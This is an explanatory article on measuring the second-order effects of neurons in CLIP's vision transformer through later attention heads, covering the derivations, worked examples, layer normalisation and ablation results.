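# Second-order effects of CLIP neurons: how neurons shape the image embedding through later attention heads

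## CLIP's image encoder and what a neuron's direct effect leaves out

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of neural networks that turn images and text into vectors, so that a computer can measure how well a text fits an image. OpenAI released it in 2021, and researchers have since used its vectors for classification, segmentation and image generation. Its image encoder contains tens of thousands of units called neurons, and it is hard to tell what any one of them does to the final vector. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) proposes describing a neuron by its second-order effect, which is what it contributes to that vector through attention heads in later layers. An older and simpler measure, the direct effect, misses most of what CLIP's neurons do because of the encoder's architecture.

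### Training on captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet. They first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned slowly because people write such varied text alongside images. They then switched to the easier task of matching captions to images.

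CLIP has one encoder for images and another for texts, and both output vectors of the same length, called embeddings. Each training step takes a batch of N image-text pairs. With the batch size that Radford and colleagues used, 32,768, there are just over a billion ways to pair an image with a text, and only 32,768 of them are real. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the cosine similarity of the N real pairs and to lower it for the other N² − N. (Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way.)

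The result is a joint image-text space, a single vector space that holds the embeddings of both images and texts. Training does not give any single coordinate a meaning, but a direction has meaning to the extent that the embeddings of certain texts lie along it. The same is true of any vector in the space, including part of an image's embedding, so a researcher who can isolate the part that one component contributed can look for texts that match it.

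CLIP can also perform zero-shot classification, which means sorting images into classes it wasn't specifically trained to recognise. The user puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a dog", embeds the resulting sentences, and picks the class whose text embedding is most similar to the image embedding. A bare class name can be ambiguous (ImageNet uses "crane" for both the bird and the machine), and captions in the training data were rarely single words. Using the template raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. The best model that Radford and colleagues trained classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, matching an earlier network, the original ResNet-50, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

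Researchers studying CLIP's internals also usually measure zero-shot accuracy. They change something in the image encoder and count how many photographs CLIP still classifies correctly. For a given image, the ranking of the classes depends only on the dot product between the image embedding and each class's unit-length text embedding. So if the image embedding is a sum of parts, each part adds its own amount to each class's score.

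### Inside the vision transformer

Radford and colleagues trained five ResNet image encoders and three vision transformers. The vision transformer is the newer design, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). Most work on second-order effects uses the smallest of the three transformers, ViT-B/32. The "B" stands for "Base", the model's size, and 32 is the width of an image patch in pixels.

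The encoder cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 49 square patches and maps each patch to a vector of 768 numbers, called a token. It adds a learned vector to each token to mark the patch's position. It also includes a class token, which corresponds to no patch and starts out the same for every image. These 50 tokens then pass through 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11 here. Each layer consists of an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which is a small two-layer network.

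Each block computes an output for every token and adds it to that token's running sum, called its residual stream. After the last layer, the encoder multiplies the class token's final vector by a fixed matrix, the projection P, to produce the image embedding, which lies in the joint image-text space. The encoder discards the final vectors of the 49 patch tokens.

In a vision transformer, attention moves information between tokens, and MLPs act on tokens one at a time (Karayalçin et al., 2026, *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*). An attention block in ViT-B/32 has 12 heads. To update the class token, a head computes an attention weight for each of the 50 tokens, and these weights add up to 1. It multiplies each token's vector by the head's fixed OV matrix and adds the weighted sum to the class token's stream. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) compares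 the attention weights to a router. The weights determine where information travels, such as from a patch showing an apple to the class token, while the OV matrix determines what information travels, such as the apple's redness.

Each MLP block in this model has 3,072 neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a token's vector and passes it through a function called GELU, which leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes strongly negative ones close to zero. The output is the neuron's activation on that token. The neuron then multiplies its write vector, which is fixed after training, by the activation and adds the result to the token's stream. So a neuron has a single write vector and 50 activations per image, one for each token.

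The image encoder has 144 attention heads across its twelve layers, but 36,864 neurons, which is too many to inspect them all by hand. Many neurons are also polysemantic, meaning that one neuron represents several concepts, often unrelated, such as ships and cars.

### The embedding as a sum

Since every block only adds to the stream, the image embedding is itself a sum. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, wrote it out along these lines, for an image I:

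$$\text{embedding}(I) = P\,z_0 + \sum_{l} P\,a_l(I) + \sum_{l} P\,m_l(I)$$

Here z₀ is the class token's starting vector, and a_l and m_l are what the attention and MLP blocks of layer l add to the class token. Each a_l splits further into one term for each head and each token that the head attends to.

A component's direct effect is its own term in this sum, in other words what it adds to the embedding through the residual stream alone. An MLP term is the sum of what its neurons write (plus a constant), so a neuron has a direct effect too. For neuron n in layer l it is

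$$p_0^{l,n}(I)\; P\,w^{l,n}$$

where p₀ is the neuron's activation on the class token, which has index 0, and w is its write vector. Both P and w are fixed. A neuron's direct effect can therefore only ever lie along one line in the joint space, and the image determines how far along it and in which of the two directions.

Layer normalisation complicates the sum of the components' contributions. Before the projection, CLIP shifts and rescales the class token's final vector using the mean and standard deviation of its entries, which depend on everything in the stream. Gandelsman and colleagues record these two numbers while the encoder runs and treat them as constants for that image. The sum is then exact for an image the encoder has already processed, but it predicts the effect of removing a component less exactly, because removing it would also change the standard deviation.

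The decomposition suits plain vision transformers best. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) notes that it does not carry over without changes to models with other forms of attention, such as attention within windows. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) still uses it for CLIP, applying it to all 384 heads of a larger model, ViT-L/14.

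### What the direct effects show

Gandelsman and colleagues used mean-ablation in their 2023 study to find out which terms of the sum matter. This means replacing a quantity with its average over a dataset, which removes its variation between images, and then checking what the model can no longer do.

The experiments used three models from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, all trained on the public LAION-2B dataset. One test replaced the direct effects of all MLP layers with their averages over ImageNet's validation set. Another did the same for the part of the attention terms that came from the class token attending to itself, and a third combined both replacements. Each test measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet as the percentage of images classified correctly.

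| Model | Unaltered | MLP direct effects averaged | Class token's share of attention terms averaged | Both averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22 | 67.04 | 69.37 | 67.32 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25 | 74.12 | 74.38 | 73.87 |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95 | 76.30 | 76.89 | 76.29 |

Replacing every MLP layer's direct effect with its average lowers accuracy by 1.1 to 3.2 points. But when the researchers did the same to the attention layers cumulatively, starting from the first, accuracy hardly changed until they reached the last four layers, and then it fell drastically. In ViT-L/14, they also kept only the 64 heads in those last four layers, averaged out all other direct effects, and projected each head's output onto 60 text directions. Accuracy was still 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the intact model.

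The direct effect is therefore a good tool for studying late attention heads. The texts that best matched individual heads suggested that some heads specialise in colours, shapes or the number of objects. These labels proved useful on the Waterbirds dataset, which puts some water birds on land backgrounds and some land birds on water. CLIP tends to classify the birds by their background, and averaging out the heads with location-related labels raised ViT-L/14's accuracy on its worst group of images from 47.7% to 72.9%.

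In the later paper on neurons, Gandelsman and colleagues accurately summarise the MLP result by calling the direct effects of MLP layers "close to constants". Constant effects aren't necessarily small, because an MLP layer could add the same large vector to every embedding, and mean-ablation would leave that vector in place. The test shows that the image-specific part of these direct effects matters little for telling ImageNet's classes apart, though it could matter more for something that ImageNet's labels don't cover. Accuracy still fell by 3.18 points, a net loss of about 1,600 correct answers on the validation set of 50,000 photographs.

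The 2023 figures come from three OpenCLIP models, while the work on second-order effects mostly concerns OpenAI's ViT-B/32. The 2024 paper repeats the attention test on ViT-B/32 and finds the strongest direct effects in layers 9 to 11, but it doesn't report the corresponding accuracy for the MLP layers. The pattern probably carries over, since the architectures are so similar. However, the smallest of the three models in the table lost the most accuracy, and ViT-B/32 is the same size, with coarser patches.

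### Why the neurons matter anyway

The experiment ablated only the MLP layers' direct contributions to the output, so the table doesn't show that CLIP could do nearly as well without its neurons. Gandelsman and colleagues altered these terms in the final sum but left the attention terms as they were, and the encoder had computed those attention terms with every neuron working normally. The 67.04% for ViT-B/16 is therefore the accuracy of a model whose MLP layers still fed all the later attention heads.

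The formula for a neuron's direct effect includes its activation on the class token but not its activations on the patches. Suppose a neuron in layer 8 of ViT-B/32 has an activation of 4 on one patch and 0 on every other token, including the class token. Its direct effect is 0 times P w, which is zero, but it still adds 4w to that patch token's stream. If a head in layer 10 gives the patch an attention weight of 0.25 when it updates the class token, then, ignoring normalisation, the head multiplies 4w by 0.25 and by its OV matrix, which adds the OV matrix times w to the class token's stream. After projection, this contribution is part of the image embedding, but the sum includes it in the head's term and doesn't attribute it to the neuron.

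Language models work the same way. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) note in *The Hydra Effect* that only units at the token position where the model produces its output can affect that output directly, and that units at other positions can affect it only through at least one attention head.

The two right-hand columns of the table suggest that most of what CLIP's attention heads add to the embedding comes from patch tokens, which neurons in earlier layers write to. Averaging out the part that comes from the class token attending to itself lowered performance by only about one point in each model. The drop should have been large if that part were the useful one. The results don't show how much of the heads' contribution originates in neurons, since patch tokens also hold the original patch vectors and the output of earlier heads.

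Neurons in the last layer are an exception because they have only a direct effect. No attention block follows them, so what they write to patch tokens never reaches the image embedding.

### Measuring everything at once

One way to measure a neuron's effect through every route is to replace its activation on each token with its average on that token over a dataset, recompute all later layers, and record how far the image embedding moves. The CLIP papers call this change the neuron's indirect effect. It includes the neuron's direct effect, its effects through later attention heads, any change in where those heads attend, and any resulting changes in later neurons.

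The term "indirect effect" can mislead readers who know it from causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that separates the routes by which a cause produces an outcome. There, its meaning depends on what is treated as the cause. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) treats the model's input as the cause and the neuron as a mediator between input and output. Everything that passes through the neuron is then indirect, which agrees with the usage in the CLIP papers. McGrath and colleagues treat the component itself as the cause, so they call the whole change the total effect and only the part that goes through other components the indirect effect. From here on, "indirect effect" means the whole change. For most CLIP neurons the choice may make little numerical difference, because setting a neuron to its average hardly changes its direct effect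 if that effect hardly varies between images.

The indirect effect covers every route from a neuron to the output, but it is a poor guide to what a single neuron does. Many neurons in CLIP encode the same concept, according to Gandelsman and colleagues, so the embedding may barely change when one of them is removed. Later layers can also make up for a missing component, a tendency known as self-repair. Because the measure combines all the routes, the size of a change in the embedding doesn't show whether a head carried the neuron's output to the class token or a later neuron reacted to it. The second-order effect counts only what travels from the neuron through exactly one later attention head to the output, with the attention weights held at the values they had when the encoder processed the image.

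## How the second-order effect is calculated

To calculate a neuron's second-order effect for an image, a researcher runs CLIP's image encoder once and records the neuron's activations and the later heads' attention weights. Everything else in the basic formula comes from the model's fixed weights. The method requires no training and no second run with the neuron removed.

### From the neuron to the class token

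Take neuron n in layer l of ViT-B/32. It has a fixed write vector w and, on image I, an activation p_i on each token i. Leaving layer normalisation aside for now, it adds the following to token i's residual stream:

$$p_i^{l,n}(I)\; w^{l,n}$$

Later blocks receive this vector as part of the token's stream. One of them contains an attention head, head h in layer k, which updates the class token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out what such a head does in a language model, and the arithmetic is the same in a vision transformer. The head maps each token's vector to a shorter value vector (from 768 numbers to 64 in ViT-B/32), averages the value vectors using its attention weights, and maps the average back to 768 numbers. The OV matrix is the product of the two maps. If x_i is the vector of token i as it enters layer k, and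 α_i is the attention weight that the head gives it, the head adds this to the class token:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{49} \alpha_i^{k,h}(I)\; W_{OV}^{k,h}\; x_i^{k}(I)$$

Each x_i is itself a sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier blocks have added. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each item and then adding, so the head's output splits into one part for each item. To get the neuron's part, Gandelsman and colleagues put what the neuron wrote, p_i w, in place of x_i. They then multiply by the projection P to reach the joint image-text space, and add up the results for all heads in all later layers:

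$$\phi^{l,n}(I) = \sum_{k=l+1}^{11}\;\sum_{h=1}^{12}\;\underbrace{\left[\sum_{i=0}^{49} p_i^{l,n}(I)\,\alpha_i^{k,h}(I)\right]}_{\text{depends on the image}}\;\underbrace{\left[P\,W_{OV}^{k,h}\,w^{l,n}\right]}_{\text{fixed by the weights}}$$

This is the second-order effect. For each head, the left-hand bracket is a single number that depends on the image I. Since the 50 attention weights add up to 1, this number is an average of the neuron's activations, weighted by how much the head attends to each token. The right-hand bracket is a vector in the joint space that doesn't depend on the image, so it only needs to be computed once.

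A neuron in layer 8 is followed by 36 attention heads, 12 in each of layers 9, 10 and 11, so it has 36 fixed vectors, one for each head. A neuron in layer 0 has 132 vectors. A neuron in layer 11 has no heads after it, so its second-order effect is zero on every image.

Either bracket can be close to zero. A neuron may be very active on a patch that no later head attends to, so hardly any of its output reaches the class token this way. The fixed vector can also be tiny, because an OV matrix that maps 768 numbers through 64 discards most directions, and the neuron's write vector may lie mostly in the discarded ones.

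### A worked example

In a much smaller, hypothetical encoder, only one layer follows the neuron's layer, and it has two heads, A and B. There are three tokens, and the joint space has two dimensions.

| Token | Neuron's activation | Head A's attention weight | Head B's attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Patch 1 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Patch 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Let the neuron's fixed vector be (1, 0) through head A and (0.2, 0.9) through head B. The weighted averages of its activations are:

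- Head A: 0 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.45
- Head B: 0 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4

The second-order effect is 1.45 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0.2, 0.9) = (1.53, 0.36). The direct effect is zero because the neuron's activation on the class token is zero.

Swapping the activations on the two patches gives 0, 0.5 and 2. With the attention weights unchanged, head A's average falls to 0.55 and head B's rises to 0.85. The effect becomes 0.55 × (1, 0) + 0.85 × (0.2, 0.9) = (0.72, 0.765).

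The activations still add up to 2.5, but the effect now points about 47 degrees above the horizontal axis instead of about 13. Suppose one text's embedding lies along the horizontal axis and another's along the vertical axis. Before the swap, the neuron adds more than four times as much to the first text's score as to the second's. After the swap, it adds slightly less to the first than to the second.

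### Why each head gives a single line

Head A's part of the effect is (1.45, 0) before the swap and (0.55, 0) after it. Its length changes but it stays on the same line, and so does head B's part. This holds for any neuron and any head, because each neuron-head pair has one fixed vector and the image affects only the number that multiplies it. That number is a weighted average of GELU outputs, which never fall below about −0.17, so it can be large and positive but only slightly negative. The pair's part of the effect is therefore limited to little more than half of its line.

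The sum over heads is less constrained. For a neuron in layer 8, it can lie anywhere in the span of the 36 fixed vectors. It stays near a single line only in special cases, such as when one head supplies nearly all of the effect or the fixed vectors are almost parallel. It also does so when the heads' averages rise and fall in proportion, as they would in the example if both patch activations doubled.

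Gandelsman and colleagues find that one direction per neuron is a good approximation in the CLIP models they tested, but the formula alone doesn't guarantee this. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, object that summing over the heads mixes several directions, and they keep each neuron-head pair separate.

### Dividing up what the heads contribute

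The formula for the second-order effect divides each attention head's direct effect on the image embedding according to where each part of that effect came from. The second-order effect is therefore already included in the sum of direct effects.

Suppose head A's whole direct effect in the example is (2, 0.5). Before the swap, (1.45, 0) of this comes from the neuron. The remaining (0.55, 0.5) comes from other neurons, earlier heads, the tokens' starting vectors and constant bias terms. Adding the neuron's second-order effect to head A's direct effect would therefore count the (1.45, 0) twice.

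In 2023, Gandelsman and colleagues split the same total by head and image patch, which let them map which regions of a photograph made it resemble a given text. The second-order method splits each of these parts further, by the earlier component that the content came from. For a head in layer 10, the possible sources include the 30,720 neurons and 120 heads in layers 0 to 9.

The method attributes the content a head reads from a patch to the component that wrote it there, even if that component copied it from another patch. For example, a neuron in layer 5 might write to one patch, and a head in layer 7 might copy that content to a second patch. If a head in layer 10 then attends to the second patch, the method attributes the copied content to the layer 7 head, although the neuron produced it.

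A neuron can also have a large second-order effect that another component cancels. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads in language models erase earlier content by writing its negative to the residual stream. If a neuron in layer 9 erased what a neuron in layer 8 had written, the two outputs would sum to zero before reaching the layer 10 heads. The formula would still give the layer 8 neuron its full effect through those heads, and the layer 9 neuron an equal and opposite one. The total would be right, but the layer 8 neuron would look more influential than it was.

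### Comparison with the logit lens

Gandelsman and colleagues call their method the "second-order lens", after the logit lens, a technique for language models. A language model's last step is to multiply its final vector by an output matrix, which produces a score for every possible next token. The logit lens applies this matrix to a vector from the middle of the model, so that a researcher can see which tokens already score highly there.

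Multiplying a CLIP neuron's write vector w by the projection P gives P w, the direction of the neuron's direct effect. The second-order lens first multiplies w by a later head's OV matrix, which gives P W_OV w. These two vectors can point in completely different directions. When most of a neuron's output reaches the class token through heads, its direct effect is very small, so texts that match P w could be a poor guide to what the neuron contributes.

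Elhage and colleagues had similarly moved on from the logit lens. They argued against treating the residual stream as the basic object to study, because it is a sum of many components' outputs, and instead multiplied out the weights along each path from a component to the model's output. Doing this for the path from a neuron through one head gives the vector P W_OV w.

The term "second-order" has different meanings in this literature. In the work on CLIP neurons, a second-order path passes through one neuron and one attention head. Elhage and colleagues count only the attention heads on a path, so their second-order terms pass through two heads. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) uses the term for interactions between features of a caption and features of an image.

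### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation rescales a neuron's output twice on its way to the embedding: when it enters the later attention block, and again just before the projection. In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Gandelsman and colleagues write the operation as

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{\gamma}{s} * x \;-\; \left(\frac{\mu\gamma}{s} - \beta\right)$$

Here μ is the mean of the numbers in x, and s is their standard deviation, with a tiny constant added to prevent division by zero. The vectors γ and β are fixed after training, and the asterisk means multiplying entry by entry. For a given image, μ and s count as constants, as in the 2023 study, which leaves a multiplication and a subtraction.

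The multiplication goes straight into the formula. For token i, the vector for a neuron-head pair becomes

$$P\left(\frac{\gamma_{\text{out}}}{s_{\text{out}}} * W_{OV}^{k,h}\left(\frac{\gamma_k}{s_i^{k}} * w^{l,n}\right)\right)$$

where the label "out" marks the final normalisation and k the one at the later attention block. This vector is no longer strictly independent of the image, because the standard deviations vary. But each s is a single number, and Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying by a number commutes with every other operation on the path. Both can therefore move into the image-dependent bracket, which becomes

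$$\frac{1}{s_{\text{out}}}\sum_{i=0}^{49}\frac{p_i^{l,n}(I)\,\alpha_i^{k,h}(I)}{s_i^{k}}$$

The rest of the vector is fixed, so the pair still has a single direction, but normalisation can greatly change the size of the effect. In the worked example, if s were 2 for patch 1 and 1 everywhere else, head A's average would be 0.75 instead of 1.45.

The subtracted part comes from the token's whole vector, not from any particular neuron. Gandelsman and colleagues split it equally among the neurons that could have contributed. For a head in layer 9, these are the 27,648 neurons in layers 0 to 8, so each share is tiny.

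An equal split is a convention, and the mean can be handled more exactly. Because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, one can subtract each neuron's own mean from its output without changing the other neurons' outputs. Elhage and colleagues in effect do this by treating the subtraction of the mean as another fixed linear step. The choice probably makes little difference to the CLIP experiments, because most of the added terms are constants, as Gandelsman and colleagues note, and mean-ablation leaves constants in place.

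The appendix's final formula differs from the derivation in two places, so anyone reproducing the method should check it before using it. The formula adds the bias term, which an earlier line defines as something to subtract, and it labels the inner scaling factor with the neuron's layer instead of the later attention layer.

### Routes that the formula leaves out

A neuron can influence the embedding in several ways that its second-order effect doesn't include. The indirect effect covers all of them.

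| Route from the neuron to the embedding | Direct effect | Second-order effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the class token's stream straight to the projection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Content that one later head carries to the class token | No | Yes | Yes |
| Content that passes through two or more later heads in turn | No | No | Yes |
| Changes in where later heads attend | No | No | Yes |
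| Changes in later neurons' activations | No | No | Yes |
| Changes in the mean and standard deviation used for normalisation | No | No | Yes |

To set its attention weights for the class token, a head computes a query vector from the class token and a key vector from every token. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, then converts the 50 results into positive weights that add up to 1. Anything an earlier component has written to the stream can affect a later head through its queries, keys or values, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-composition, K-composition and V-composition. A neuron that writes to the class token can change the query, and with it all 50 weights. A neuron that writes to a patch can change that patch's key, which raises or lowers the patch's weight and shifts the other weights in the opposite direction. Changes to the values alter the information the head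 carries.

The second-order effect is V-composition with a neuron in place of the earlier head. The calculation uses the recorded attention weights, so it omits any influence the neuron had on them. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the neuron's effects through queries and keys for future work.

Elhage and colleagues studied induction heads in small language models. These heads continue a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that came after it. They rely on a head in an earlier layer that adds information to each token about the one before it. The induction head uses that information in its keys to decide where to attend, so a measure that followed only values would miss the earlier head's role.

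Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, found something similar in a two-layer model with one head per layer. Each input contained two names, one of them twice, and the correct output was the name that appeared once. The later layer used the earlier layer's output mainly through queries and keys. These examples concern heads in toy models, so they don't establish how common such effects are among CLIP's neurons. Still, they show that a small second-order effect doesn't prove a neuron is unimportant. Vision transformers also contain register neurons, which produce a few very large token vectors that later heads attend to heavily.

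Researchers can also estimate composition from the weights alone, without running the model. Elhage and colleagues do this for a pair of heads by multiplying their matrices and dividing the size of the product by the sizes of the two matrices. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) argues that a few dominant directions can inflate this score and that it is sensitive to how the weights are scaled. The second-order effect doesn't use that normalisation and is in the same units as the embedding. It also takes into account whether the neuron was active on a given image and whether the head attended to the right patch, which can't be determined from the weights alone.

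The second-order formula starts from a neuron's activation, after its own GELU, and follows only paths that meet no other neuron. It leaves out later neurons because the algebra that works for heads doesn't work for an MLP block. When the attention weights and normalisation statistics are held constant, a head processes each item in the residual stream separately. A later neuron adds up all its inputs before applying GELU, so its response to one item depends on the rest. If its other inputs add up to −3, an extra 1 barely changes its activation, but if they add up to 2, an extra 1 raises it by about 1. No fixed vector can describe this effect. Elhage and colleagues stop their expansion at MLP layers for the same reason.

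The second-order effect excludes, by definition, content that passes through more than one head. For example, a neuron might write to patch 1, a head in layer 9 might copy the result to patch 2, and a head in layer 10 might carry it from there to the class token. Elhage and colleagues call such a chain a virtual attention head, and the OV matrix of a two-head chain is the product of the two heads' OV matrices. The effects of these chains could be calculated too, because every step is linear when the attention weights and normalisation statistics are held constant. However, a neuron in layer 8 of ViT-B/32 has 36 routes through a single head, 432 through two heads and 1,728 through three.

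Elhage and colleagues devised a way to measure the overall effect of chains of attention heads. They run a model once and save its attention patterns, then run it again with those patterns fixed. In this second run they save each head's output but add nothing to the residual stream, so no head receives anything from another. In each further run they add the outputs saved from the previous run, which allows paths one head longer, and record how much the model's predictions improve. In a two-layer language model without MLP blocks, chains of two heads improved predictions only slightly. The researchers suspected that chains might matter much more in larger models, and CLIP's smallest vision transformer has 12 layers. The same procedure could in principle work for CLIP if the MLP blocks' outputs and the normalisation statistics were also fixed at their recorded values.

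## Ablation tests of where the effects lie and how simple they are

The second-order formula gives one vector for every neuron and every image. For ViT-B/32 and ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, that is about 1.7 billion vectors, not counting the last layer, where they are all zero. Gandelsman and colleagues used mean-ablation to find out which of these vectors matter for classification and how much of their detail CLIP can lose.

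### Editing the sum

The main experiments use OpenAI's ViT-B/32. The researchers computed each neuron's average second-order effect over about 5,000 images from ImageNet's training set. Then, for each validation photograph, they replaced the effects of all 3,072 neurons in one layer with those averages and measured zero-shot accuracy. Writing φ for a neuron's second-order effect and φ̄ for its average, ablating layer l turns the image embedding into

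$$\text{embedding}(I) - \sum_{n=1}^{3072}\left(\phi^{l,n}(I) - \bar\phi^{\,l,n}\right)$$

Nothing inside the encoder changes. It processes the photograph as usual, and the researchers edit the embedding afterwards.

Radford and colleagues reported 63.2% for the unaltered model. *Continual Learning in Open-vocabulary Classification with Complementary Memory Systems* (2023) gives 59.7% for its own run of the same model and suggests that most of the difference comes from Radford and colleagues combining several prompt templates. Gandelsman and colleagues plot their baseline without printing the number. Any loss calculated from their printed accuracies is therefore uncertain by three or four points.

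### Which layers matter

Ablating layer 8, 9 or 10 reduces accuracy the most. Ablating layer 9 lowers it to 29.6%, roughly half the intact model's accuracy. These layers come just before attention layers 9 to 11, which have the largest direct effects on the embedding. This pattern is expected because a neuron's second-order effect can only be large if influential heads come after it.

Neurons in the early layers have far more heads after them, but most of those extra heads add little to the embedding directly. The effects measured for later neurons also include what they build from earlier ones. If a neuron in layer 2 responds to a curved edge, and a neuron in layer 8 uses that edge to recognise a wheel, the wheel's contribution to the embedding is counted under layer 8. So the small losses from ablating early layers mean that little of those neurons' output reaches the embedding without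 further processing, though CLIP could still depend on them heavily.

The researchers repeated the tests on a ViT-L/14 trained on the LAION dataset, using a tenth of the validation photographs. Even so, the layer-by-layer ablations took five days on one A100 GPU. The largest drop was smaller than in ViT-B/32, and the losses were spread over more layers. ViT-L/14 has 24 layers instead of 12, so each layer may contribute less. This is a guess, because the models also differ in patch size and training data.

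Another repeat of the ablations used ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of ImageNet's classes. For layers 8 to 10 of ViT-B/32, the trends were the same as on photographs, so the evidence does not come from only one kind of image.

### A few images per neuron

To see how selective the neurons are, Gandelsman and colleagues ranked images separately for each neuron by the length of its second-order effect. They then replaced the effect with its average on every image except those where it was large, and accuracy hardly changed. When they instead replaced each neuron's effect only on the 100 images where it was largest, accuracy dropped significantly.

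The second version of the test replaces each neuron's effect only on its own top 100 photographs, which makes 307,200 replacements per layer. If the ranking covered the whole validation set, that is an average of only about six of the 3,072 neurons per photograph. Replacing those few effects did more damage than replacing nearly all the others.

According to the paper, each neuron has a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images, but the researchers don't define a threshold for "significant" in this experiment. A hundred images would be 2% of the 5,000-image sample they used for the averages, but 0.2% of the full validation set. In a later application, which lists the concepts in a photograph, they count a neuron as active on an image if its effect is above the 98th percentile for ImageNet images. By definition, that rule makes a neuron active on about 2% of images.

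The 2% is best understood as a share large enough to preserve accuracy. It doesn't measure how selectivity varies between neurons, and some neurons may well have broad effects. Still, the two tests are convincing about the general pattern. Thousands of small effects evidently didn't add up to anything important for telling ImageNet's classes apart.

### One direction per neuron

The formula allows a neuron's second-order effect to point in different directions on different images, so Gandelsman and colleagues tested whether one direction would do. For each neuron they took the largest effects in the training sample and computed their first principal component, the single direction along which they vary most. This is the neuron's main direction, r. They then approximated every effect as

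$$\phi^{l,n}(I) \approx x^{l,n}(I)\; r^{l,n} + b^{l,n}$$

where b is the neuron's average effect and x is a single number that depends on the image. Replacing all the effects in a layer with these approximations lowered accuracy only negligibly, whichever layer they chose.

This result is more informative in layers where ablation greatly reduces accuracy. In layer 9, replacing the effects with constants lowers accuracy by at least 30 points, so an approximation that recovers nearly all of that drop must retain most of what matters for classification. Almost any approximation would score well in an early layer, because even full ablation lowers accuracy only slightly there.

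The paper defines x as the length of the effect's projection onto r, which creates two problems for anyone repeating the experiment. A length is never negative, so it doesn't record which way the effect points along r. Projecting the whole effect also counts part of the average twice, once in x and once in b. Subtracting b first and keeping the sign of the projection avoids both problems.

The approximation is also much cruder than you would expect from the accuracy. In layer 9, the first principal component explains only 48.2% of the variance in the second-order effects, so using one direction per neuron leaves out about half of it.

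The discarded parts may cancel out when the encoder adds up its neurons. For example, 60 neurons might be strongly active on a photograph of a dog, each adding 1 unit along a shared "dog" direction and 1 unit in a random direction of its own. In each neuron, the random part is as large as the shared part. But over all 60 neurons, the shared parts add up to a vector of length 60, and the random parts to one of length about √60, or 7.7. Dropping the random parts would hardly change the total.

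Real neurons probably don't cancel this neatly. All the neurons in a layer feed the same later heads, and two that respond to the same patch also share attention weights. A change in where the heads attend could therefore push many effects sideways together. Comparing the layer's total effect before and after the approximation would show how much they cancel, but the paper reports only the accuracy.

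The missing variation might also lie mostly in directions that don't separate ImageNet's classes, such as one that distinguishes close-ups from distant views. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because when the correct class scores well above the runner-up, the gap can shrink a lot without changing the prediction.

The main direction therefore summarises a layer's contribution to this classification task well, but describes an individual neuron's behaviour only roughly. This approximation may not carry over to other architectures, since Bu and Gandelsman obtained a different result for whole neurons in CLIP-ResNet.

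### The comparison with indirect effects

For layer 9, Gandelsman and colleagues ran the same tests on the indirect effect, for which the later layers have to run again.

| Effects ablated in layer 9 | Accuracy afterwards | Variance explained by first principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order | 29.6% | 48.2% |
| Indirect | 52.3% | 11.0% |

The right-hand column gives a strong practical reason to use the second-order effect. The best single direction captures 11% of the variation in a neuron's indirect effect, so there is little point in describing that effect with one vector. The low figure isn't surprising, since the indirect effect includes the reactions of later heads and neurons, which depend on everything else in the image.

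The accuracies are stranger. Ablating the indirect effects is the broader intervention, yet it leaves accuracy 22.7 points higher.

Gandelsman and colleagues attribute this to self-repair. When the encoder runs again with layer 9 averaged, later layers can make up for part of the loss. When they edit the final sum instead, the later layers have already run and can't compensate. This explanation is plausible, but they infer self-repair from the gap, and no experiment shows a later component of CLIP compensating when layer 9 is averaged.

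### How a counterweight can look like a repair

The same gap could appear without any component compensating for the loss of layer 9, if later neurons normally cancel part of what layer 9 writes. Rerunning the encoder without layer 9's contribution removes their cancelling output too. Subtracting layer 9's contribution from the finished embedding leaves that output in the sum, so the correct class's score drops more than it should.

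These cases are hard to tell apart, as a hypothetical photograph shows. Each number is a contribution to the correct class's lead over the runner-up.

| | Counterweight | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of layer 9 | +10 | +10 |
| Later response in the intact model | −7 | 0 |
| Everything else | +4 | −3 |
| Lead in the intact model | 7 | 7 |
| Later response without layer 9 | 0 | +7 |
| Lead when the encoder runs again without layer 9 | 4 | 4 |
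| Lead when layer 9 is subtracted from the finished sum | −3 | −3 |

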